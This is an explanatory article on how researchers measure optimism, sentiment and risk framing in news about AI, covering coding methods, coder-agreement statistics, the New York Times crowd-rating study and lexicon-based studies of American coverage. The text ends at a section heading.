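# Measuring how AI talks, news and policy texts frame risk and optimism

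## What is measured when a text about AI is called optimistic or alarmed

Content analysis is a family of methods for describing large collections of text by sorting and counting what is in them. Communication scholars, political scientists and computer scientists have long used it to study elections, wars and the economy, and now use it to study artificial intelligence (AI). They collect newspaper articles, parliamentary speeches, forum posts or interviews, and try to find out whether people who talk about AI in public emphasize its promise or its dangers, and whether the balance has shifted.

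Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, cites two studies of AI news that found opposite trends. Chuan, Tsai and Cho studied American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that coverage was mostly positive but grew more negative. Korneeva and colleagues studied British and American news from 1980 to 2020 and found that sentiment grew more positive. The studies may both be right, since they cover different periods and newspapers, and "positive" may not mean the same thing in both. Comparing their results requires knowing what each study measured.

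### Frame, sentiment, stance and optimism

The usual definition of a frame comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that framing means picking out certain parts of a situation and making those parts more salient, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. A frame need not include all four. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters singled out certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

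AI can be framed in the same way. One columnist might present the loss of human control as the problem, competition between companies as the cause, recklessness as the moral failing and a licensing law as the remedy. Another, writing about the same week's events, might present foreign rivals as the problem and slow building permits as the cause. Both could do this without stating anything false. Much of the framing comes from what each columnist leaves out, which counting the words on the page will not detect.

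To show that framing can matter even when the facts stay fixed, Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, 72 per cent chose the safe programme when told that 200 people would be saved, but only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

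Sentiment is how positive or negative the language of a text is, whatever the text is about. Stance is the position a speaker takes for or against a stated target, such as a law, a claim or a technology. An optimism measure scores whether a text presents AI as likely to turn out well or badly. People easily mix up these terms in ordinary speech, but an invented sentence shows how they differ: "Regulators welcomed a deal to curb the dangers of AI." The sentiment is positive because the regulators welcome something, the frame is one of risk, and the regulators' stance is in favour of regulation. Whether the sentence is optimistic is unclear. It describes AI as dangerous, but the deal may work, so two careful readers could score it differently unless they have been told how to treat such cases.

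Two more invented sentences show how freely the four can combine.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Frame | Stance on regulation | Expected outcome of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators welcomed a deal to curb the dangers of AI. | Positive | Risk | In favour | Left open |
| It would be a tragedy if officials strangled the technology that will cure cancer. | Negative | Medical progress | Against | Good |
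| The machines will be brilliant, tireless and indifferent to whether we live. | Positive on balance | Existential risk | None | Bad |

Existential risk, in the last row, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

News adds another difficulty because the reporter and the people in the story may disagree. The journalist who reports that regulators favour regulation, as in the first sentence, may not favour it. Hamborg and Donnay, in *NewsMTSC*, a set of labelled news sentences for training software, point out that earlier work on sentiment towards a particular target drew mostly on reviews and social media, where writers tend to show their feelings more openly than reporters do. Researchers also disagree about what "stance" means. *Stay Tuned*, a 2025 paper on language models, describes stance detection as estimating the emotive tone of a text towards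 a specific topic, which is close to sentiment towards a target. But tone can differ from position, since a minister can speak coldly about an AI bill and still vote for it.

The same coverage can count as favourable when judged by its tone and worried when judged by the risks and benefits it discusses. Graves-Sandriman covers 240 British newspaper articles, published up to the end of 2023, about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or audio after training on large amounts of existing material. The articles contained more positive words than negative ones, but they gave substantially more attention to concerns than to benefits. This difference may be partly because the articles described benefits in broad terms such as "opportunities" but raised specific concerns, mainly misinformation and existential threat.

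Graves-Sandriman proposes four categories of frames for a new technology: what it is taken to be, how new it is, what it is like to use, and whether it is good or bad. In the generative AI articles, the most common frame was about newness. Words presenting the technology as revolutionary appeared in 63.8 per cent of articles, against 14.6 per cent for words likening it to a human. "Revolutionary" is hard to place on a single scale from optimism to alarm, since a revolution can be good or bad. The scheme allows it to be recorded under newness without being classed as either optimistic or alarmed.

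### From a pile of articles to a trend line

Almost every study of this kind follows the same steps. The researcher chooses a corpus (the collection of texts to analyse), filters it for texts about AI, and settles on a unit, such as the article or the sentence. The researcher then writes a codebook of rules for assigning labels, labels the units, and adds up the labels over time. Each step can introduce errors, and later steps rarely remove them.

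A corpus can represent less than the researcher thinks. A newspaper database is a sample of what publishers have licensed to it. If a tabloid joins the database in 2015, average tone may change that year even if no journalist writes differently. The archive behind Graves-Sandriman's study holds only text, so it would omit a photograph of a menacing robot above a mild article.

The keywords used to select texts can change the tone that is measured. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, gave 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates at a selective college, the same instructions for listing keywords that would find tweets about a given event. For the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the median list had seven words, and 59 per cent of all the words suggested appeared on only one person's list. No two lists were the same.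 The researchers then retrieved the tweets matching each list and scored them all by the same method, adding up positive and negative words. Public reaction in the month after the bombing looked extremely negative with some lists, slightly negative with others, and fairly positive with a few that picked up expressions of community spirit.

A researcher who searches for "superintelligence" will collect more alarmed texts about AI than one who searches for "machine learning". Vocabulary also changes over time, so a fixed keyword can gradually miss one side of a debate. King and colleagues give the example of "gay marriage", which supporters came to call "marriage equality". Graves-Sandriman's filter required "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening of an article. The earliest article it found dates from 13 March 2023, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that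 made generative AI famous, in November 2022. The sample therefore excluded any articles in British newspapers between those dates that described ChatGPT in other terms.

A keyword search may still be the better option. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues, 2021) compared two reasonable ways of collecting *New York Times* articles on the economy, searching by keyword and using news archives' subject categories. The two methods produced radically different collections. The paper recommends keyword searches, which other researchers can at least inspect and repeat.

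The unit of analysis determines how much a passing remark counts. If one sentence in a forty-sentence article mentions extinction, coding by article puts the whole article under the label "mentions existential risk", while coding by sentence puts only one fortieth of it there. Sentences also fit frames poorly. Entman noted that one sentence may perform several of a frame's functions and that many sentences perform none. Barberá and colleagues found advantages in coding longer segments of articles instead of single sentences. In debates and interviews the speaker is a natural unit, but a speaker who is hopeful about medicine and frightened about weapons then gets only one label.

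A codebook has to settle cases that a definition leaves open, such as an article that quotes a scientist dismissing talk of extinction as fantasy. A study that counts this as an existential risk article measures attention, while one that excludes it measures something closer to belief. Either rule is defensible, but the resulting percentages are not comparable, and readers who see only a chart won't know which rule the study used. Graves-Sandriman complains that some studies claim to identify frames but actually list topics, such as politics or research. Criteria from the communication scholars Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson are meant to prevent this. They require a frame to have identifiable conceptual and linguistic features, occur commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. Graves-Sandriman identified the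 frames alone, which makes it hard to show that they meet the last criterion.

Researchers use several kinds of method to label texts. Human coders, who may be trained assistants or strangers paid online, read each text and apply the codebook. A lexicon is a list of words with assigned scores or categories, and a program scores a text by counting those words. A supervised classifier is a program that learns from texts people have already labelled, then labels the rest. A topic model is a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, without anyone naming the categories in advance. Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, so a researcher can sort new texts by how similar they are to known examples. In LLM labelling, a large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, assigns labels according to written instructions.

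Each method can go wrong in its own way. People tire and read the same text differently, word counts ignore context, and classifiers reproduce the quirks of whoever labelled their examples. A topic model may produce topics that no reader would recognise, and a language model can apply a plausible rule that is not the one in the codebook. Combining methods can catch some of these errors. Graves-Sandriman read 20 of the generative AI articles closely and used them, along with a thesaurus and an earlier study, to build word lists. Software counted the words across the whole sample, and a manual check of every article then removed words that the writer had negated, questioned or used about something else. Checking every article by hand is feasible for 240 articles but not for 240,000, which is why people turn to automated methods. Grimmer and Stewart (2013) write in *Text as Data*, their guide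 for political scientists, that automation substantially cuts the cost of analysing large collections but is no substitute for careful thought.

The last step is adding up the results, and the most common mistake here is to confuse a count with a share. If 5 of 100 AI articles concern existential risk in one year and 20 of 1,000 do so a few years later, the number has quadrupled but the share has fallen from 5 per cent to 2. Both results are accurate, but the count better indicates how often a reader would come across the idea, while the share better indicates its place within AI coverage.

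### Precision, recall and the trend they can distort

To check an automated method, researchers have people label a portion of the texts, the validation sample, and compare. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that the method finds. A method can buy one at the expense of the other. If it labels everything as existential risk it has perfect recall and dreadful precision. So studies usually report F1 as well, the harmonic mean of the two:

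F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, and a method cannot hide a bad score behind a good one.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles concern existential risk. A classifier marks 80 articles as concerning it, and 40 of those are correct. Precision is 40/80, or 0.50, recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and F1 is about 0.62. But the classifier overestimates the share of articles about existential risk, at 8 per cent instead of 5.

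Such an error doesn't fully cancel out of a trend, even if it is there every year. Suppose the true number doubles to 100 the following year and the classifier behaves exactly as before, finding four fifths of the true cases and wrongly marking about 4.2 per cent of the others. It now marks 80 true cases and 38 false ones, 118 in all. The measured share has risen by less than half, although the real share has doubled. If the classifier's error rates change, for example because journalists start to use "existential" about threats to publishing, the measured share can rise while the real one stays flat. *Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression. Can We Fix It?* makes the general point for communication research that labelling mistakes bias statistics calculated from the labels unless the researcher builds those mistakes into the model.

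### How much coders agree

All these scores count the human labels as correct, so it matters how much humans agree with each other. The obvious measure, the percentage of texts that two coders label the same way, is almost useless for rare categories.

A high rate of agreement between coders can be misleading when they mark few articles. Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles and each marks 5 as being about existential risk, but only 2 of those are the same. They agree on 94 articles, the 2 that both marked and the 92 that neither did. A third coder who marked none, without reading the articles, would agree with each of them on 95.

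Jacob Cohen introduced the kappa coefficient in 1960 to deal with this. Kappa compares the agreement that coders reach with the agreement they would reach by chance, if each handed out labels at random in the same proportions as before:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the chance that both coders mark an article is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Expected agreement is therefore 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.035 / 0.095, which is about 0.37. The coder who marked nothing gets a kappa of zero. By the cut-offs in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper on this problem, values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate discordance, so the two coders count as discordant even though they agree on 94 per cent of the articles.

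Statisticians call this a paradox, and some hold it against kappa. Xie (2013) describes the coefficient as unreliable for general use and highly controversial. For a study of existential risk, though, the low kappa seems about right. The coders marked 8 different articles between them and agreed on 2. Scoring either coder against the other gives precision, recall and F1 of 0.40. The 92 articles that neither marked were probably easy ones about chip sales or homework, so agreement on them shows little about whether the coders understand the category under study in the same way.

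The critics have a better case when it comes to comparing kappas between studies. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a formula for two coders who are equally skilled and equally likely to be right about any text:

kappa = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Suppose two coders each have a 0.97 probability of labelling a text correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 94 per cent of texts however common the category is. But kappa falls as the category gets rarer, even though the coders are equally accurate. It is 0.88 when half the texts belong to the category, 0.59 when one in twenty does, and 0.23 when one in a hundred does. A kappa of 0.6 for "mentions existential risk" may therefore reflect more skill than a kappa of 0.8 for "positive or negative".

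The same arithmetic affects how researchers choose a sample for testing their coders. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing positive and negative cases, which is sensible because 100 random articles may contain only a handful of true cases. But, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* warns, a sample with extra rare cases produces a higher kappa than the full population would. A study that tests its coders on a balanced sample and then applies the codebook to ordinary news should tell readers that it did both.

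Another oddity of kappa, less well known and arguably worse for research on trends, is that it can rise when coders differ more in how often they use a label. If, in the example, one coder instead marks 8 articles and the other marks 2 of those same 8, they still agree on 94. Expected agreement falls slightly and kappa rises to 0.38, even though one coder now marks four times as many articles as the other for existential risk. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that many communication researchers prefer, is calculated by pooling the two coders' labels before working out chance agreement, and it is about 0.37 in both versions of the example. Alpha can also be used with more than two coders and with missing labels. Readers can't tell from either coefficient that the coders disagree about the very percentage the study will publish, so they have to check how often each coder used the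 label.

### Whether the number means what it says

A measure is valid if it captures what it is said to capture, and coders can agree perfectly while using an invalid one. Two people with the same list of cheerful words will agree on every article's score, but the score may have nothing to do with what the writer expects from AI. Grimmer and Stewart insist that researchers establish validity for each new problem, since a method that works on one kind of text may fail on another. For instance, a general lexicon that scored "intelligence" as a positive word would count every mention of artificial intelligence as positive language.

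Validity depends partly on how well a measure fits the concept, which researchers can often judge before seeing any data. The table of invented sentences above shows the problem with measuring sentiment in a study meant to describe optimism. Entman raised a related objection to coders who tally positive and negative messages and draw conclusions about the dominant meaning. Ten mild reassurances deep in an article do not outweigh a headline about extinction, but a tally counts all eleven messages equally.

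Precision, recall and F1 measure how closely a classifier matches human judgement. This check can be no more reliable than the human coders. If two coders reach a kappa of 0.37 with each other, it isn't clear what it would mean for a classifier to match one of them at 0.9, since the classifier may have learned that person's habits.

A valid measure should change along with other evidence. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A count of news mentions of existential risk that stayed flat through that month would be suspect. Opinion polls are a looser comparison because, as Entman noted, finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences what the audience thinks, since readers bring their own ideas to it. If a measure shows news coverage of AI becoming more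 alarmed while polls show no change in public opinion, the measure may be faulty, or the coverage may not have changed readers' views.

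## Paid readers rate thirty years of The New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research collected every article that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all. They paid people online to read the paragraphs that mentioned AI and judge how hopeful each was about the technology's future. They describe their work as the first to quantify public concerns about AI by analysing texts directly.

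### From 3 million articles to 8,000 paragraphs

Paying people to read 3 million articles would have cost too much, so the researchers kept only paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Many of the paragraphs containing "robot" were irrelevant, but the researchers expected the raters to filter them out.

Raters read paragraphs because a single sentence can lack context and a rater given a whole article might skim past the relevant passage. In one of the study's examples, the first sentence praises AI's potential and the second warns that a link with weaponry could lead to a backlash against "its" advancement. A rater who saw only the second sentence would not know what "its" meant.

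The raters worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three of them separately read each paragraph and scored, from 1 to 5, how closely it related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which of a list of specific hopes and concerns it contained. Raters earned 15 cents per reading, so the total bill of $3,825 would cover three readings each of 8,500 paragraphs.

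The list drew on a 2008–09 study at Asilomar in California, which Horvitz co-chaired, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2014. In both, AI researchers discussed the long-term effects of their field. The list had eight hopes, for work, education, transport, healthcare, decision-making, entertainment, the merging of humans with machines, and the singularity, a hypothetical point after which technology advances unimaginably fast. The seven concerns were loss of control, lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics, lack of progress, and harmful versions of merging and the singularity. A separate measure, engagement, was the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

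Fast and Horvitz averaged the raters' scores. They kept paragraphs with an average relevance above 3, grouped them by article, and called an article optimistic if its average attitude score was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3. This rule gives mild opinions the same weight as strong ones. If an article has one AI paragraph, and two raters give its attitude a 3 (the midpoint) while the third gives it a 4, the average is 3.33 and the article counts as optimistic, just as it would if all three had given it a 5.

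### Why not use a sentiment score

Fast and Horvitz say that traditional sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism, though they don't test the claim. Their attitude score concerns what a passage implies about the future of AI, which a writer can convey in unemotional language.

*Exploring Optimism and Pessimism in Twitter Using Deep Learning* (Caragea, Dinu and Dumitru, 2018) later tested how well sentiment classifiers could predict the optimism ratings people had given 7,475 tweets. The sentiment classifiers were right for 55 to 68 per cent of the tweets, against 80 per cent for a classifier trained on the optimism ratings themselves. Since 63 per cent of the tweets were optimistic, labelling every tweet optimistic would have matched or beaten most of the sentiment classifiers. The test was harsh, because some of the classifiers had been trained on film reviews and a "neutral"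 result always counted as wrong. The tweets were also not chosen for being about AI. Still, one of the sentiment classifiers scored 13 per cent of the pessimistic tweets as positive.

*Tweeting AI* (2017), a study of Twitter posts, treats "positive" and "optimistic" as synonyms, measures both with a word-counting program, and reports that the result agrees with the newspaper study. The two studies measured different things, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Fast and Horvitz are not entirely consistent about the distinction either, since they introduce their optimism results as a way to "track public sentiment".

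### More coverage, steady optimism and growing fears

AI coverage shrank after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter" of disappointment with the field, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began rising sharply in late 2009. According to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the study for general readers, the share of *Times* articles that discussed AI was more than four times higher in 2016 than in 2009. The researchers don't know what caused the rise, but they note that it followed advances in neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. Through that story, Horvitz may have contributed slightly to the trend he later measured.

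Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Confusingly, both HackerNoon and a caption in the paper describe optimism and pessimism as "balanced", which presumably means that the ratio stayed about the same. But a ratio that moves between two and three to one is not very steady. Among articles that leaned either way, the pessimistic share would range from 25 to 33 per cent.

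The specific hopes and concerns changed more. For each one, the researchers calculated the percentage of each year's AI articles that had at least one paragraph expressing it.

| Theme | What the raters looked for | Change in share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Humans lose control of powerful AI systems | More than triple its 1980s level in recent years |
| Ethics | AI lacks ethical reasoning and does harm | Up |
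| Work (concern) | AI displaces human jobs | Sharply up in recent years |
| Lack of progress | The field advances more slowly than expected | Highest in 1988, then down, with a late uptick |
| Work (hope) | AI makes work easier or unnecessary | Down |
| Healthcare | AI improves health, for example through diagnosis | Up |
| Education | AI improves how students learn | Up |

Fears grew while optimism kept its lead, and a hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose the newspaper publishes 100 AI articles in one year, of which 60 are optimistic, 25 are pessimistic and 2 mention loss of control. Later it publishes 400 in a year, of which 240 are optimistic, 100 are pessimistic and 24 mention loss of control. Optimistic articles still outnumber pessimistic ones by 2.4 to 1, but the share mentioning loss of control has tripled and their number has risen twelvefold. Some of those 24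 may also be optimistic overall, since one paragraph about loss of control is enough to count as a mention.

The overall score also combines different kinds of pessimism. In 1988 the *Times* reported on an industry that had failed to build the machines it promised. In 2015 it reported that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared machines that could make decisions but had no morality. Both count as pessimism on a five-point scale, so the score could stay flat even as the worry shifted from AI achieving too little to AI achieving too much.

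### How reliable the ratings are

Raters agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, and 70 per cent of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz call both rates high, but the second is less impressive once chance agreement is considered. Optimism was two to three times as common as pessimism, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 56 to 63 per cent of the time. The paper does not make clear whether 70 per cent is how often pairs of raters agreed, which would put kappa at only about 0.2 to 0.3, or how often all three agreed, which would put it nearer 0.5. Much of this disagreement should cancel out over hundreds of articles, so the yearly ratio is more trustworthy than any one article's label.

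The researchers had to decide how many of the three raters needed to mark a hope or concern before it counted. They tested the options on one theme, military applications, by checking every paragraph that at least one rater had marked. Requiring one vote gave a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1.00. Requiring two raised precision to 1.00 but lowered recall to 0.59, and requiring all three lowered recall to 0.18. They chose one vote because many themes were rare.

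That perfect recall is an artefact of the method, as the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it a proxy. They checked only paragraphs that at least one rater had marked, so requiring just one vote was bound to include every true case among them. The figures also imply that the average rater marked only about 59 per cent of the military passages that at least one of the three had marked. If raters miss passages independently, all three would have missed around one in ten military passages.

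False positives are a bigger worry. A killer drone is easy to recognise, but precision may be lower for vaguer themes. If each rater wrongly marked "loss of control" in 1 per cent of 8,000 paragraphs, the one-vote rule would produce nearly 240 false cases, more than the 231 mentions of loss of control that the study found in thirty years.

Those 231 mentions average fewer than eight a year, and the baseline for the 1980s covers only four years. When counts are this small, chance can change them a lot. If an average of two articles a year express some fear, chance alone will produce a year with none about one time in seven, and a year with four or more about as often. The late rise in fears of losing control is believable, particularly given the publicity around Musk and Hawking, but "more than triple" is too precise. Readers can check the counts by downloading the data from Microsoft's *Public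 Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

### Readers of the 2010s, texts of the 1980s

Crowd rating relies on the errors of many independent judges cancelling out. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, gave sentences from British party manifestos to political scientists and to online workers, and found that the two groups' ratings produced indistinguishable estimates of party positions. They caution that the task has to be simple and the workers must not share a bias, because adding workers reduces random error but does not correct a mistake they all make.

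The *Times* study fits neither condition well. Benoit and colleagues rejected an existing scheme of 56 categories as too complicated for a crowd, and instead asked workers to sort each sentence by policy area and then place it on one scale. Fast and Horvitz asked for two scores and a decision on each of about fifteen themes. Their raters also all had the hindsight of people living in the 2010s. A *Times* article from the 1980s suggested that a new kind of computing might be the key both to AI and to controlling Star Wars, President Reagan's planned missile defence. Some readers at the time may have found that reassuring. Raters thirty years later knew that the system had never been built, and had grown up with films about murderous robots. Averaging three raters' scores does not show how a reader in 1986 would have judged the article.

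Software also has difficulty with older texts. Temple University's *Automated content analysis* (2017) describes a 2015 study by Burscher and colleagues in which a news-topic classifier was much less accurate on articles from a different period.

The list of themes was equally modern. It came from expert discussions held between 2008 and 2014, and its definition of loss of control mentions the then-recent film *Ex Machina*. A fear that was common in 1986 but forgotten by 2014 would probably not have been on the list. The researchers wanted to know which worries had faded and which had grown, but their design was much better suited to finding the ones that had grown.

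The filter could also miss relevant paragraphs. A paragraph about "expert systems", the commercial AI of the 1980s, reached the raters only if it also contained one of the three keywords. The *Times* also puts periods in initialisms, as Zwicky (2009) noted in *Periods and type size*, and even printed the name of a branch of AI as "N.L.P." (Zwicky, 2011, *A little more periodophilia*). A search for "AI" would miss "A.I." unless the software ignored punctuation, and the paper doesn't say whether it did. Most articles probably spell out "artificial intelligence" at least once, so the effect on coverage should be slight, but a fear expressed in a later paragraph that said only "A.I." could have been lost.

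### One newspaper and the public

The study's title refers to "public perception", but its data come from one newspaper. Fast and Horvitz defend the *Times* as a proxy, arguing that no other collection shows a general audience's thinking so far back. That is a fair reason to use it, but it does not justify their conclusion that the public increasingly believed dangerous AI might soon be possible. The articles they quote on loss of control and ethics report the worries of computer scientists, Musk and Hawking. A rise in such articles shows that prominent people had begun to say alarming things and that editors considered this news.

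Another newspaper might have given different results. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) describes a study of more than 7,500 articles from 2019 to 2021 that counted the *Times* among liberal-leaning outlets. Those outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones, according to Neuroscience News' *Partisan Media Bias Shapes AI Sentiment*. If the same was true in earlier decades, the *Times* may have been less optimistic about AI than the American press as a whole.

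The researchers made one check outside the newspaper. They trained a classifier on the *Times* ratings to recognise concern about loss of control, then ran it on posts mentioning "artificial intelligence" from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site. Precision was 0.8 on a sample of 100 posts, and the trend resembled the one in the *Times*. This is useful evidence that the rise was not limited to one newsroom. But Reddit's users don't represent the public either, they may have been discussing the same news stories, and the check covers only one concern over five years.

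Research on other technologies suggests that coverage sometimes follows public opinion and sometimes doesn't. Neresini and Lorenzet (2016), in *Can media monitoring be a proxy for public opinion about technoscientific controversies*, compared Italian coverage of nuclear power from 1992 to 2012 with surveys and found that words about risk and danger correlated very highly with public opposition. But *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* examined biotechnology and found no support for the older idea that the sheer amount of coverage goes with public opposition. For AI, only opinion polls can settle the matter, and Fast and Horvitz had none spanning the period.

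Later papers sometimes confuse the press with the public. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the study found "growing public interest in AI after 2009", but the study found an increase in articles. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) more carefully refers to coverage in the *Times*, but calls the measures "sentiment".

The findings are dated because the articles stop six years before ChatGPT, and the researchers' interpretation is dated too. HackerNoon quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, as saying that researchers would be baffled if they could build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future. It presents the growing fear of rapid progress as a conflict between "public perception and reality" that might lead to bad regulation. The progress of the following decade makes that fear much harder to dismiss as a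 misunderstanding.

Nobody can now repeat the ratings on the same platform, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. By 2023, up to 46 per cent of its workers were already using AI to do their tasks, according to a study from that year cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

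## Word lists and sentence parsers applied to news before and after ChatGPT

Scoring articles with a lexicon costs far less than paying people to read them. A program calculates what percentage of an article's words are on the lexicon's positive and negative lists, and it can score thousands of articles in minutes.

Suppose a small lexicon has four positive words ("benefit", "intelligence", "promise", "success") and four negative ones ("disaster", "failure", "risk", "threat"), and a news report contains this sentence: "Artificial intelligence is not a threat to anyone, the company's founder said, and the risk of disaster is a myth." Three of its 20 words are negative (15 per cent) and one is positive (5 per cent). Subtracting the negative percentage from the positive one gives a score of −10, which is very negative even though the founder is saying that AI is harmless.

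Even the one positive match is a mistake, since it comes from the technology's name. An 800-word article that spells out "artificial intelligence" eight times would gain a percentage point of positive language from the name alone. If the newspaper's editors switched to "AI", the score would drop, and a researcher might report that coverage had become gloomier.

*When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) showed that a word's tone depends on the field. Finance researchers had been measuring the tone of company documents with the Harvard dictionary, a word list from psychology and sociology. The paper tested the dictionary's negative words on 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. It found that 73.8 per cent of the matches were words that are not normally negative in a financial document. For example, "tax", "cost" and "capital" describe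 the ordinary running of a business, and "vice" usually appeared as part of "vice president".

Some of these errors were worse than random noise because they varied by industry, so a researcher could easily mistake a difference between industries for a difference in mood. "Cancer" was a common negative match for drug companies, and "mine" accounted for over a quarter of the negative matches in one mining company's 1999 report.

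Loughran and McDonald then compiled their own list of 2,337 words that are negative in finance, only about half of which were also on the Harvard list. Companies whose reports used more of these words tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing. Sorting companies by the Harvard list showed no such pattern. The correlation was weak, at about −0.02, but stock prices depend on much besides wording. "Risk", the tenth most common Harvard match, is not on the new list because companies use it routinely. Researchers studying news about AI may want to count that word, so a lexicon that works well for finance could be unsuitable for their purpose.

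Negation is easier to handle, though a simple rule misses some cases. Loughran and McDonald cancel a positive word if "no", "not", "never" or one of three similar words appears among the three words before it. They don't do the same for negative words, since companies often write that they "did not benefit" from something but rarely call their earnings "not terrible". People often deny dangers when they discuss AI, so a lexicon for AI news would need the rule for negative words too. In the invented sentence, the rule would cancel "threat" but still count "risk" and "disaster", because they are negated by "myth", which is not one of the six words.

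Rules like these don't help with quoted speech. The opinion in the example belongs to the founder, and the score is the same whether the journalist agrees with it or refutes it in the next paragraph. If journalists start quoting more worried people, average tone will fall even if the journalists' own views have not changed.

### Tone and talk of the future in American news

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, applies two lexicons to the same 14,752 news and magazine articles from 14 American outlets. Every article contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the corpus excludes opinion pieces.

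The first lexicon belongs to LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that psychologists often use. Its Tone score combines positive and negative words into one index. The second is a "foresight" dictionary with separate lists for hopeful and fearful language about the future. Some entries are stems, so "threat" also matches "threatens" and "threatening". For each article, Paluch calculated the percentage of the article's words that matched each foresight list, converted it into standard deviations above or below the average article, and subtracted the fearful score from the hopeful one.

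Paluch preregistered a prediction that tone and the foresight index would both rise. Tone instead fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.039), while the foresight index rose by 0.026 a year (0.016 to 0.037). Paluch concludes in the thesis that coverage became slightly more negative in tone, but that its discussion of the future focused more on opportunity.

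These changes are small, adding up over seven years to about 0.22 standard deviations for tone and 0.18 for foresight. If the scores follow a bell curve, an article from the end of 2024 would have a more negative tone than one from the start of 2018 about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nothing had changed. An ordinary reader would not notice a drift this small, but with almost 15,000 articles it is unlikely to be chance.

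The two measures can diverge, since an article can describe current lawsuits and job losses and still be optimistic about the technology's future. But the foresight index can rise because articles contain more hopeful words or fewer fearful ones, and Paluch reports only the difference between the two counts. "More oriented to opportunity" might therefore mean "less occupied with threats". The counts also include words from passages that aren't about AI.

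The search phrase is another weakness, as Paluch acknowledges. It misses any article that refers only to "ChatGPT" or "generative AI", and such articles may have become more common after 2022.

Paluch compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from AllSides, a company that judges media bias. Tone fell at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The yearly rise in foresight was 0.069 standard deviations smaller in left-leaning outlets than in centrist ones, and 0.063 smaller in right-leaning ones. Given how many articles each group supplied, this implies that foresight rose by roughly 0.08 standard deviations a year in centrist outlets and almost not at all in the other two groups.

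The contrast is less certain than its tiny p-values indicate, because the statistical model gave each outlet its own average but not its own trend. With only 14 outlets in three groups, one centrist publication that expanded its business pages could produce much of the effect, which would then appear in the model as an effect of centrism. The study of 2019–2021 coverage found liberal-leaning outlets more negative, which Neuroscience News attributes partly to concern that AI amplifies social biases. This finding does not conflict with the thesis, since two groups can differ in tone and still become more negative at the same rate.

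Paluch also compared the 30 days before and after OpenAI released GPT-1 (June 2018), GPT-3 (May 2020) and ChatGPT (November 2022). Foresight did not change after any of the releases. After GPT-3, tone began to fall so fast that one month's decline would be about four times the decline over the whole seven years. GPT-3 is an unlikely cause, because it came out three days after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and within weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had restricted sales of facial recognition to the police.

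Around ChatGPT's release there was no significant change overall, but the trend in tone turned upwards in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards in right-leaning ones. Splitting such short windows by political leaning can give absurd results. After GPT-1's release, the slope for centrist outlets changed by −0.258 standard deviations a day. That adds up to almost eight standard deviations over a month, even though the analysis excluded articles more than three standard deviations from the average. The slope probably reflects a handful of articles.

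### Parsing sentences for danger

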